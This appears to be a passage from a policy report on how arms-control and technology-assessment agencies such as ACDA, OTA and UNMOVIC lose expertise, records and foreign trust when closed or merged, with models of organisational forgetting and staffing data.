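The people who had negotiated the treaty also mattered. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator and ACDA's director during the talks, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty, and many European allies opposed it. Secretary of State George Shultz announced later that month that the United States would keep to the restrictive reading in practice, while maintaining that the permissive one was fully justified, as the Los Angeles Times' *THE REYKJAVIK SUMMIT* recounts. Shultz was responding to the allies, so diplomacy probably mattered more here than the file.

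The argument then moved to Congress, where the two sides relied on different records. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based the permissive reading on the treaty's text and negotiating history in a 1987 study. Senator Sam Nunn relied heavily on the ratification record, meaning what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty, and reached the opposite conclusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. *ABM TREATY INTERPRETATION* summarises a study by minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which listed four main sources for interpreting a treaty: its terms, the negotiating record, the ratification record and what the parties later did. An agency that has kept only the signed text has the treaty's terms but lacks the other three sources.

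Good records are not enough to win such disputes. ACDA existed throughout the one over the ABM Treaty, yet the permissive reading still became official policy under Reagan and his successor. Criticism from the original negotiators damaged that reading's credibility, and ACDA restored the restrictive reading soon after President Clinton took office, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The records and the people who understood them could not stop a president from adopting the permissive reading, but they made it easier for a later president to reverse it.

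### OTA's reports and its lost methods

OTA's records survived its closure unusually well, and the Federation of American Scientists put the reports online. But Graves and Schuman (2020) warn in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that a successor would have to start without the original office's "expert networks or institutional norms". They consider the staff's knowledge and outside contacts at least as important to Congress as the reports.

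OTA staff from several disciplines worked with advisers, outside reviewers and people with a stake in the subject to produce studies that could run to hundreds of pages. This method is easy to describe, but a new director would also need to know whom to invite to an advisory panel on, say, nuclear waste, how to handle two reviewers who contradict each other, and when a draft is fair enough for both parties to accept. OTA's staff had settled such questions many times. Some of what they learned is in former assistant director Peter Blair's 2013 book about the office, but a reader would still need practice to apply it.

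OTA's network of outside experts has probably decayed more than its method. The network consisted of working relationships, and someone who advised OTA at 45 in 1995 would be 76 now. A new office could find other experts within months, but it would take longer to learn which of them are reliable, and they would take longer to trust the office to treat their comments fairly.

Some of OTA's old routine isn't worth restoring. Graves and Schuman want a new office to work faster, help ordinary members as well as committee chairs, and give more attention to ethics and economics. They think GAO has competently built up its own technology assessments, but they worry about the effect of its bureaucracy and culture. They therefore propose leaving most of the work with GAO and adding a smaller office for emerging technology. If they are right, a revived OTA would have had to change many of its methods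 anyway, so less has been lost than a full list of those methods suggests.

A routine can outlive an agency if another organisation keeps using it. When the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention already supplied procedures and a body of experts, which Holum thought made the task much simpler. When OTA closed, no other organisation in the United States kept using its procedures.

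### What UNMOVIC saved before it closed

UNMOVIC tried harder than ACDA or OTA to preserve what it knew. Its staff wrote a history of about 1,400 pages, the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes*, and published it on 27 June 2007, two days before the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate. The *Compendium* covers the inspections and Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, but not its nuclear programme.

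UNMOVIC left technical information that could help someone build weapons out of the published version of the compendium, as the UN Security Council heard that June. It also removed the names of individuals, countries, and foreign companies and banks, so a future inspector can learn from that version how Iraq bought equipment abroad but not who sold it.

Some tacit knowledge was written down. Ewen Buchanan, UNMOVIC's former spokesman, gave The Herald an example. Iraq had said that one of its plants made single-cell protein, a food or feed product grown from microbes. The UN sent leading biological weapons experts to inspect it, but Buchanan said a specialist in making the protein would have seen within five minutes that the plant was not set up to make it. Inspectors also learned not to judge a site by whether it had the usual safety equipment, because Iraq's weapons makers often did without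 it. Both lessons are short and easy to teach, but inspectors had to make the mistakes before anyone could write the lessons down.

The unpublished material went into an archive of paper files, photographs, videotapes and equipment. Its box files would have stretched 1.5 kilometres laid end to end, and some contained instructions for making nerve agent and preparing anthrax as a weapon. In September 2007, staff clearing out a filing cabinet found a vial they feared held phosgene, a poisonous gas used in the First World War, and the discovery set off a security alert at UN headquarters. The vial held a harmless solvent, but no one in the office had known what it was. Physical records usually lose their value in this way, because no one can identify them.

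Because the archive was dangerous, the Security Council restricted access to it. Confidential documents are closed for 30 years and strictly confidential ones for 60, after which the Secretary-General is to review them every five years, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. Anyone who needs them sooner must apply to a committee of three senior UN officials, who can recommend access to the Council. If the period runs from UNMOVIC's closure, the confidential files will stay closed until the late 2030s. A new inspectorate could presumably get access earlier, but it would need the agreement of the Council, which took four years to agree on closing UNMOVIC.

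After the invasion in March 2003, an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country and published its findings in 2004. UNMOVIC never saw the background material, so Russia doubted the findings. The UN's own records on Iraq's weapons therefore largely stop at the invasion, before anyone could compare the inspectors' estimates with a full search.

The archive also could not preserve the inspectors' experience. UNMOVIC had a roster of about 350 trained experts in 63 countries, who cost it nothing from day to day and could be called up quickly. Council members discussed keeping such a roster but never did. Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007) still listed preserving UNMOVIC's expertise as an open question that October, and Buchanan predicted that the roster "will wither". One obstacle was money, since Iraqi oil had paid for UNMOVIC and no one had agreed to pay for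 a successor.

Peter Prosser, who had run UNMOVIC's biological section, described expertise that a roster of inspectors can retain but an archive cannot. David Kelly, a British specialist who had inspected Iraq's biological sites for UNSCOM, used to visit every month, and Prosser would ask him to speak to the team. Prosser said they could learn more from Kelly in an hour and a half than from Prosser himself in a week and a half. Kelly died in 2003, and by late 2007 Prosser was helping to archive the files on Kelly's investigations.

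UNMOVIC closed in an orderly way on 29 February 2008. It had $12 million and about eight months after its mandate ended to complete the work. But all the experts' contracts had ended by that June, when the Secretary-General said in his final report that the world could still benefit if someone found a practical way to preserve the commission's experience.

### Measured rates of forgetting

Nobody has measured how fast a closed agency loses its institutional memory, but economists have measured a related loss in factories. As a factory gains experience, it needs fewer hours of work to make each unit. If those hours rise again after production slows or stops, the factory has presumably lost some of the knowledge gained from experience.

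The usual model assumes that a constant share of the remaining knowledge disappears in each period:

K(t) = K0 × e^(−d × t)

K0 is the stock of knowledge when work stops, K(t) is what remains after t years, d is the yearly decay rate, and e is about 2.718. Researchers usually estimate a step-by-step version. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, for instance, sets the stock of experience in each period equal to a fraction λ of the previous stock plus the factory's latest output. If λ is 1, no experience is lost. If production stops, only the fraction λ of the stock survives each period, so for monthly data d equals −12 times the natural logarithm of λ.

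The best-known estimates of how fast organisations forget come from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found very fast forgetting. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, giving their result as a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month.

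Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the primary records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building, since a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will need more hours even if it has forgotten nothing. Hidalgo gives the new rate of forgetting as 3 to 6 percent a month, but Thompson's own summary is that the rate "may well be zero".

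Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner, where the hours needed for each aircraft rose again after the company cut output. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its production experience each month. The table converts the monthly rates into yearly ones.

| Product and estimate | Lost each month | d, per year | Left after 1 year | Left after 4 years |
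|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990, high | 25% | 3.45 | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| Liberty ships, 1990, low | 15% | 1.95 | 14% | 0.04% |
| Liberty ships, 2007, high | 6% | 0.74 | 48% | 5% |
| Liberty ships, 2007, low | 3% | 0.37 | 69% | 23% |
| TriStar airliner, 2000 | 4% | 0.49 | 61% | 14% |

Hidalgo concludes from Thompson's figures that a shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but this is true only if it loses 6 percent a month. At 3 percent a month it would take almost two years, and with no monthly loss it would never happen.

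For example, UN inspections in Iraq stopped for 47 months, or 3.9 years. At the TriStar rate, d × t is 0.49 × 3.9, or 1.91, and e^(−1.91) is 0.15, so the inspectorate would have kept about 15 percent of its practical knowledge.

In these models, performance falls more slowly than knowledge. Suppose that each doubling of knowledge cuts the time a task takes by 20 percent, so each halving makes the task take 25 percent longer. A fall in knowledge from 100 percent to 15 percent is about 2.7 halvings, so an inspection would take roughly 85 percent longer than before. The team would speed up again as it gained practice.

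UNMOVIC's record can't test this prediction, because the formula describes an organisation that stops work and does nothing to preserve what it knows. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, but it had inherited UNSCOM's archive and some of its staff, and had spent more than two years training.

### Why factory rates may not fit policy work

A shipyard repeats nearly the same task, and the hours it takes are easy to count. Policy work rarely repeats itself so closely, and a good treaty interpretation has no obvious unit of output. Its value can also depend on one detail that nobody has needed for years. If knowledge of the 1972 negotiations had faded at the TriStar rate, only about 0.2 percent would have remained by 1985. Yet Smith and Nitze could still explain in some detail what the two sides had wanted. Their recollections may have been selective, but they had clearly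 kept far more than 0.2 percent.

Studies of other workplaces suggest that how quickly an organization loses knowledge depends heavily on the kind of work it does. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania for a year and a half and found that the shops lost knowledge quickly. Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks (2008), in *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, found virtually no loss over seven years of projects at an architecture and engineering firm. The engineering firm is much closer to OTA or ACDA, since its professionals worked on long projects and presumably documented them.

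Car-parts suppliers fall somewhere in between. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvements at 295 suppliers of one carmaker. Forgetting affected 16 percent of the gains from repetition and 13 percent of those from deliberate improvement projects, according to the University of Illinois. Deliberate projects therefore protected against forgetting only slightly better than repetition did.

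However, all these organisations were still operating. The engineering firm's result suggests that an agency loses little knowledge while its professionals keep working there, so a hollowed-out agency may retain much of its knowledge if some experienced staff stay. The result is much less informative about an agency that dismisses everyone. Nearly all of UNMOVIC's remaining staff left on a single day, for example, and a constant monthly rate of loss is probably the wrong model for such a sudden departure.

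The model also doesn't fit a sealed archive, which becomes easier to use with time. UNMOVIC's confidential files may open in the late 2030s, but an inspector who was 40 when the commission last worked in Iraq, in 2003, will be about 75 by then. A successor that wants both the files and someone who can explain them would have to get access early or record the former inspectors' explanations while they can still give them.

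## Specialists with security clearances

Secret cables are useful only to cleared specialists, who have the security clearance to read them and the technical expertise to understand them. One example is a physicist who can judge from intelligence reports whether another country has tested a nuclear device. Universities train physicists and a background investigation can clear them, but they need years on the job to learn how the treaties, the inspectors and the other departments work.

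ACDA had a group of these specialists. Most of them moved to the State Department in 1999, so the merger didn't immediately destroy their expertise. The department lost much of it later, first as careers in arms control became less rewarding and then when it reorganised the work badly in 2005.

### Career specialists and rotating diplomats

The State Department has two personnel systems. Foreign Service officers are diplomats who change jobs every two or three years, in Washington and abroad. Civil servants tend to stay in one job for years, sometimes decades. Norman Wulf, a former deputy assistant director of ACDA, described the difference at a 2008 hearing published in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2009). He compared a civil servant who had worked on one subject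 for 20 years with a diplomat who had started on it the year before. He thought the difference in experience was fundamental, though he didn't doubt that diplomats could think long-term.

ACDA relied heavily on civil servants, who could hope to rise to office director and into the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service. This became harder after the merger. According to *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State* (Wulf, Rust and Ward, 2008), a report by a volunteer task force of mostly former officials, the State Department cut the number of senior executive posts in the field and gave several office director posts to diplomats. A civil servant's grade depends on the post, so when a diplomat gets the next post up, the expert below has to change subject, leave or stop advancing.

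GAO's *State Department* (2009) shows how much the path narrowed by comparing staffing in the separate arms control and non-proliferation bureaus in 2004 with staffing in the single bureau that had replaced them by 2008.

| Civil service posts | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executives | 16 | 8 |
| GS-15, the grade just below | 40 | 50 |
| GS-15 posts for each senior executive post | 2.5 | 6.25 |

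The department had a reason to cut its most senior posts. In 2004 its Inspector General had called the bureaus top-heavy and blamed this for the poor promotion prospects of junior civil servants. The extra GS-15 posts may have helped some of them, but experts already at GS-15 now had much worse odds of another promotion. Patricia McNerney, the acting head of the merged bureau, defended the reorganisation at the second hearing but agreed with the department's critics that more senior executive posts were needed, so that young officers could see a career that didn't stop at GS-14 or GS-15.

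The department was giving leadership posts to diplomats, who didn't particularly want the jobs either and had good reason to avoid them. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of the Foreign Service officers in the non-proliferation bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. Only two were promoted in the merged bureau between 2006 and 2008. By 2008, 28 percent of the Foreign Service posts in the affected bureaus were vacant, up from 17 percent in 2004.

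The pattern seems to have continued. Ratz found in 2013 that the department had struggled to recruit and keep technical experts. Holum, summarising that study, partly blamed the shrinking number of senior posts and the growing share of them held by diplomats. Holum thought an expert could learn to negotiate more easily than a generalist on a three-year rotation could learn arms control. Some diplomats have done it very well, and Holum named several, including Stephen Ledogar, but those who spent the necessary years on the subject often saw their careers stall.

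### The merger of two bureaus in 2005

After 1999, ACDA's former staff worked mainly in three State Department bureaus, for arms control, non-proliferation and verification. The Inspector General reported in 2004 that the arms control bureau had too little to do and the non-proliferation bureau had too much, and recommended merging them. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced the merger in July 2005, and the new Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation opened on 13 September.

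The merged bureau opened without a plan for assigning people to jobs. Three of its offices had no employees on the first day, according to Dean Rust's *Reorganization Run Amok*, published by the Arms Control Association. Rust counted more than 200 employees affected by the merger. GAO's figure is 440, but it includes the verification bureau, contractors and people on loan.

A panel of four political appointees decided who would go where. It met in secret and at first included no career officials. It chose acting directors from outside the bureaus' own civil servants for five of the twelve offices, including those responsible for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for Iran and North Korea. Rust wrote that the panel had passed over several officers with excellent reputations, including some with more than 20 years' experience and some who had led offices.

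Rust had retired from the non-proliferation bureau a few weeks after the reorganisation and was clearly angry about it. But Andrew Semmel, a member of the panel and one of the four political appointees, confirmed much of the account, and he had little reason to exaggerate the damage. He told the Senate that staff had fled into early retirement and other jobs, taking a great deal of experience in multilateral diplomacy with them (Semmel, 2008, *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation*). The department also confirmed that the head of its new office on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction had sent colleagues an informal job advertisement that listed loyalty to President Bush and Rice as a qualification. The department made the official withdraw it.

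The department said in its defence that nobody had lost grade or pay and that the panel had broken no rules. Linda Taglialatela, a senior personnel official who joined the panel's meetings after staff complained, said some people always leave when an organisation changes. She conceded that the process should have been more open and that employees should have had a say much sooner.

Fewer people left than these accounts suggest. In fiscal 2006, 12 percent of the new bureau's full-time civil servants left, compared with a departmental average of about 8 percent. The bureau had roughly 180 civil servants, so the difference comes to about seven people. Some of those seven may have left for reasons other than the merger. McNerney said that the new office of the Director of National Intelligence had lured some staff away with better-resourced jobs.

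However, the losses were concentrated. State Department officials told GAO that the office dealing with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost 9 of its 14 staff because of the reorganisation, which limited its ability to monitor the IAEA's programme of technical help for member countries. A bureau's overall attrition rate can look tolerable while one small office loses most of the people who understand its subject. The department could not say whether it had kept its experienced staff overall, because it had never set a target for doing so.

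### How many posts disappeared

Semmel told the Senate that the merged bureau had about 16 percent fewer permanent posts than the two old bureaus combined. Taglialatela replied that the department had eliminated no posts and had only moved some to other bureaus, mainly the verification bureau. GAO's later count allows a rough check of these claims.

| Permanent posts | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
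| Arms control and non-proliferation | 278 | 247 | −11% |
| Verification | 84 | 103 | +23% |
| Total | 362 | 350 | −3% |

The department was mostly right about the total. Semmel's figure is higher than GAO's for the merged bureau, possibly because the two figures are for different dates. The missile defence office, for example, first went to the verification bureau and joined the merged bureau only in June 2007.

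But moving posts did not solve the problem that had justified the merger. The Inspector General had found the non-proliferation staff overworked and recommended a smaller verification bureau. The reorganisation instead enlarged the verification bureau and gave the merged bureau new duties with fewer people. Semmel said that many offices came to depend on interns, retirees and other temporary help, and that temporary staff outnumbered career staff in at least one of them.

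Some of the cuts also affected work that a later government wanted. One senior official told GAO that the reorganisation had reduced the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people in three offices to four people in one. The official gave this as an example of greater efficiency, which it probably was in 2005, when the Bush administration had little interest in such talks.

McNerney also pointed to a fall in vacancies, from about 12 percent in the two old bureaus just before the merger to about 8 percent in 2008. GAO found that the civil service vacancy rate rose from 10 percent in 2004 to 17 percent in 2008, though it included the verification bureau and took its second count several months after McNerney spoke. Neither figure is a good measure of expertise, because a post counts as filled whether its holder is new or has 20 years' experience.

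### What steady attrition does

A simple calculation shows how quickly an agency's original staff can disappear without any mass dismissal. If a constant share *a* of the remaining staff leaves each year and nobody new arrives, the number left after *t* years is:

N(t) = N0 × (1 − a)^t

ACDA had 250 staff when it closed, nine years before the 2008 hearings. The rates below are assumptions, because nobody seems to have tracked ACDA's former staff as a group. The lowest rate is close to the State Department's average for civil servants.

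| Assumed yearly loss | Left of 250 after 9 years | Years until half have gone |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 118 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 97 | 6.6 |
| 15% | 58 | 4.3 |

The department did hire new people. If it had lost 10 percent of its staff each year and replaced every leaver on the same day, all 250 posts would still have been filled after nine years, but 153 of the staff would have joined since the merger.

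The formula assumes everyone is equally likely to leave, so it probably understates how fast experience is lost. People close to retirement are more likely to go, and they tend to know the most. But someone who leaves after nine years may have taught a colleague a good deal.

### The layoffs of July 2025

The State Department had separate arms control and non-proliferation bureaus again by 2025, when it decided to merge them for a second time. According to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, the plan would also reduce the number of people working on these subjects, continuing a trend that began with the loss of ACDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was less concerned about the new structure but also worried about cuts to the department's skilled workforce.

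On 11 July 2025 the department dismissed 1,353 employees in the United States, 1,107 of them civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers. The civil servants, more than four-fifths of the total, are the group that stays on one subject for decades. In 1999 and 2005 no one was dismissed, and the losses came from people who chose to leave.

The total covers the whole department, and most of these people did not work on weapons. As of late 2026 there seems to be no public breakdown by specialty, so the losses in nuclear testing, verification and chemical weapons are uncertain. They could be serious even if the numbers are small, as they were in the IAEA office after 2005. The three fields also need different people, since a seismologist who can tell an underground explosion from an earthquake can't replace a chemist who knows which industrial chemicals a country could turn into nerve agent.

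### How long it takes to replace a specialist

To replace such specialists, a government has to recruit, clear and train new people, then give them time to gain experience. The table gives a rough timetable for one new specialist.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 6 months | Assumed |
| Security clearance | 8 months | Approximate average for top secret, early 2025 |
| Basic training | 1 month | UNMOVIC's first course for inspectors |
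| Experience | 5 to 10 years | Assumed |

Done one after another, these steps take 6 to 11 years. The clearance figure is only a guide, because the State Department investigates its own applicants and may be faster or slower than the government-wide average. A policy job may also require much more initial training than an inspector's course provides, and the earlier hypothetical case allowed a year for that training.

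The assumption about experience matters most. It rests on Wulf and Holum's view that a three-year rotation is too short, and on the fact that some of the officers the panel passed over in 2005 had more than 20 years of experience. A newcomer is useful well before that, and a chemist hired at 45 already knows the chemistry. But on these figures, even cutting clearance times from eight months to two would shorten the process by less than a tenth. Slow clearances probably put off some applicants, but they are not the main reason expertise takes so long to rebuild.

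Recruiting young people was not the main obstacle in 2008 either. McNerney told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that a fifth of that year's Presidential Management Fellows, graduates on a selective federal training scheme, had applied for a single post in the bureau. (President Trump ended the scheme in February 2025.) McNerney was more worried about a shortage of mid-career staff. The top managers would retire within five or six years, and there were too few people to succeed them because the government had hired less earlier. A later hiring drive can't fix this quickly. If an agency hires nobody for five years, then ten years after hiring resumes it will have almost no one with 10 to 15 years' experience, unless it can attract people from elsewhere.

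UNMOVIC's experience suggests that a much faster timetable is possible. By November 2002, it had trained the 267 experts on its roster in six courses, or about 45 experts per course.

The UN could do this because it recruited people who already knew about missiles, microbes or chemical plants, and taught them how to inspect. Other employers had paid for their years of experience and kept paying their salaries between missions. A national agency could do the same with a reserve of cleared specialists in laboratories and universities who train together every year. This would work only while those employers kept enough experts in the subject, and someone would have to pay for the training, as UNMOVIC's roster showed.

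Rehiring former staff is faster still, because they are already trained and have most of the experience they need. Wulf and colleagues recommended trying to bring them back, with special hiring authority if necessary. Many were still within reach in 2008. According to the biographies in the task force's report, Rust and Linda Gallini, who had led offices dealing with the IAEA and the treaty, were consultants for Brookhaven National Laboratory, and Sharon Squassoni, once a nuclear safeguards expert at ACDA, was at the Carnegie Endowment. All three had volunteered to help write the report, so they were probably easier to win back than most.

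Rehiring former specialists saves time only if the agency is rebuilt soon. Experts who leave government eventually lose their clearances and have to apply again, and their knowledge of secret programmes goes out of date. Rust had served for more than 35 years by 2005. If the political wait lasts three years, a new agency can fill many posts with people who used to hold them. After 20 years it has to start with recruits, and rebuilding takes closer to the 6 to 11 years in the table.

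### Whether the expertise had already spread

The argument against this concern is that ACDA had lost its monopoly on arms control expertise by 1992, because the departments of State, Defense and Energy had built up their own specialists, so closing the small agency removed a duplicate. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argued more broadly that ACDA's mandate was flawed once the Cold War had ended, and that arms control was only one way of protecting the country.

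The careers in the task force's report support the claim that expertise had spread. Victor Alessi, a physicist, was a division chief at ACDA before running the Energy Department's arms control office. Edward Ifft, another physicist, negotiated nuclear treaties for the State Department and later helped lead the Defense Department's on-site inspection agency. Some of the largest reserves of knowledge are still outside the State Department. Goodby and Koplow suggest in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* that a new agency might take over functions from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, and from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

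Events after 2005 offer some evidence that the cut from 22 people to four did not destroy the government's ability to negotiate with Russia about strategic weapons. The next administration began talks on the New START treaty in 2009, and the two presidents signed it in April 2010. The negotiators could build on the first START treaty, but they still needed people who understood missiles, warheads and inspections, and the government found them within months. The argument that expertise had spread looks largely correct for nuclear forces. The Defense and Energy departments have to employ such people anyway because they run the American arsenal.

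It looks weaker for the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the State Department's office lost 9 of its 14 staff, officials told GAO that monitoring had suffered, so experts elsewhere had not made up for the loss. Wulf also said in 2008 that the whole US government was losing its knowledge of IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to show that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. No other department had as strong a reason as State to preserve that knowledge.

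Some of the people who left State kept working for the government, for example in the new intelligence office, so the country still had their expertise even though the bureau had lost it. McNerney said the bureau often borrowed specialists from the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies for its delegations. Borrowing can work well for a negotiation with a fixed date, but it is less suited to watching one treaty or international agency every day for years, because the lending department will want its expert back.

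## Trust of foreign governments and inspected parties

A new agency can hire experts or borrow them from other departments, but how much they achieve abroad depends partly on whether foreign officials trust them. That trust comes from knowing the people they are dealing with, and from those people being senior enough to make promises. It also comes from expecting the agency to keep secrets and use what it learns only for the agreed purpose, and from believing that a commitment made this year will still hold under the next president.

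Inspectors also need the trust of whoever has to let them in. This is usually a government, but for an AI safety body it may be a company with an unreleased model.

### Rank and turnover in American diplomacy

Norman Wulf told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2008 that when an American official goes abroad for talks, the host government sends someone of the same rank. ACDA's director and four assistant directors all needed Senate confirmation, so several of its officials could expect to meet senior counterparts. Wulf said that by 2008 office directors were doing work that confirmed officials used to do. They presumably met other office directors, who would have to refer any real concession to their superiors. Andrew Semmel told the same hearing that much of the negotiating had fallen to office directors and to deputy assistant secretaries like himself.

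Semmel's superiors also kept changing. Between the spring of 2003 and December 2007 he served under five assistant secretaries. Three of them were only acting, and when he left, all four people in the bureau's front office held acting or temporary positions. A foreign negotiator dealing with an acting official has to wonder whether the next one will hold the same position. In his written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Semmel said this had made negotiations difficult, "though we prevailed on many of these skirmishes". Low rank and high turnover therefore seem to have made American diplomacy harder without stopping it.

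An office director who has worked with the IAEA for 15 years may have better contacts in Vienna than an assistant secretary who leaves after 11 months. After 2005 the State Department lost some seniority and some contacts, since the office that dealt with the IAEA lost most of its staff while the posts above it kept changing hands. A president can restore rank fairly quickly by nominating people and getting them through the Senate, but contacts take years to build, and they hardly build at all if the senior official changes every year.

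Other governments may also doubt that American commitments will last. As an example, Graham told the hearing that Russia backed out of the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia had always said it would carry out the reductions only while that treaty stayed in force. Graham also argued that other countries had mainly wanted a ban on nuclear tests in return for permanently giving up nuclear weapons, and the United States had stopped pursuing ratification of the ban.

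Senator Daniel Akaka, who chaired the hearing, feared that other countries would see the merger of the arms control bureau as a sign that American concern was weak and fleeting. Wulf expected a new independent agency to reassure them. This is plausible, but the treaty decisions probably mattered far more to foreign governments than how the State Department was organised, and a new agency couldn't have reversed those decisions.

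### How UNSCOM lost its standing

UNSCOM had few means of its own for finding out what Iraq was hiding, so it depended on help from governments. The United States gave it reconnaissance photographs and, at UNSCOM's request, installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services, which were helping to conceal the weapons. But the same services protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened for news of weapons would also learn how his security worked.

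On 6 January 1999, two American newspapers reported that the United States had taken advantage of this. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation to eavesdrop on the elite units guarding Saddam and track his movements. The information reportedly helped the United States target the regime in the December 1998 air strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

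American officials had a partly convincing defence. UN resolutions had explicitly called on governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and Iraq had chosen to use the same people to hide its weapons and guard its leader. The United States gave the intercepts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that the officials called this extra intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission.

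On 2 March, a second report, in the Washington Post, described conduct that was harder to excuse. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras around Iraq to its Baghdad headquarters. According to Springer's summary of the Post's account in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they also hid antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with banned weapons, and nobody had told UNSCOM about the antennas. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, said they had known nothing about it.

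If that is true, stricter rules on how UNSCOM handled intelligence would not have prevented the second operation. To prevent it, UNSCOM would have had to refuse the equipment or find its own technicians who could take it apart and check it.

The January reports that UNSCOM had assisted United States intelligence did it considerable damage. They relied on sources in Annan's office. Annan's spokesman denied that the Secretary-General was convinced of the charges, in the UN's *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Butler, already facing criticism in the Security Council, announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

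Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and routine monitoring on 31 October, months before the first story appeared, so the reports did not end the inspections. The reports mainly made it harder to argue that the same organisation should go back.

### UNMOVIC's safeguards

In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended how to resume inspections. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so it was hardly hostile to inspectors. If anything, it wanted the new system to be more intrusive than the old one. But it also recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, and using inspections only to carry out the Security Council's resolutions, as Springer reports.

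Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC that December, adopted much of this. It made the staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. It also called for recruiting staff from as many parts of the world as possible and giving them cultural as well as technical training. Hans Blix, the chairman, added a rule that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence about where to look, but UNMOVIC would not collect information for them in return.

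These safeguards had drawbacks. UNMOVIC had to pay for people whom UNSCOM had often borrowed, and could afford to only because it had Iraqi oil revenue. The rule on intelligence also gave governments less reason to share any.

It is hard to say how well the safeguards worked on Iraq. They made no visible difference for almost three years, since Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until September 2002. On 14 February 2003, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had almost always given inspectors prompt access. But by then American and British forces were gathering nearby for an invasion, so Iraq was probably acting more out of fear than trust.

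Other signs suggest that Iraq remained suspicious. In a speech on 6 January 2003, Saddam accused the inspectors of doing intelligence work, such as compiling lists of Iraqi scientists. Few of those scientists agreed to talk to the inspectors in private. Iraq also held up an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft's flights for UNMOVIC until 10 February. UNMOVIC still had the same basic difficulty as UNSCOM, because it needed equipment, such as the U-2, that only a few governments had.

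The safeguards probably did more for UNMOVIC's standing in the Security Council. China, France and Russia had abstained when the Council created the commission in 1999, but in November 2002 all 15 members voted for Resolution 1441, which strengthened its powers. Russia, which had wanted to get rid of UNSCOM, was the only member that didn't vote to end UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007.

Some of this was self-interest. By 2002 Russia and France saw inspections as a way to avoid a war, so they had reason to support almost any competent inspectorate. Still, their support would have been harder to defend if people had believed that UNMOVIC was working for American intelligence, and no scandal like UNSCOM's seems to have come out while it was in Iraq.

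The Council could write better rules within a year of the scandal, but a reputation for following them takes longer to build, because inspectors must handle secrets for some time without misusing them. UNMOVIC had only 111 days of inspections to do that.

### The end of New START inspections

New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each 18 on-site inspections a year. In one type of inspection, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.

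The two countries carried out 328 inspections in total. Each made only two in 2020, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. That leaves 324 for the previous nine years, or exactly 18 a year for each side. They apparently used every inspection the treaty allowed, including in the years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

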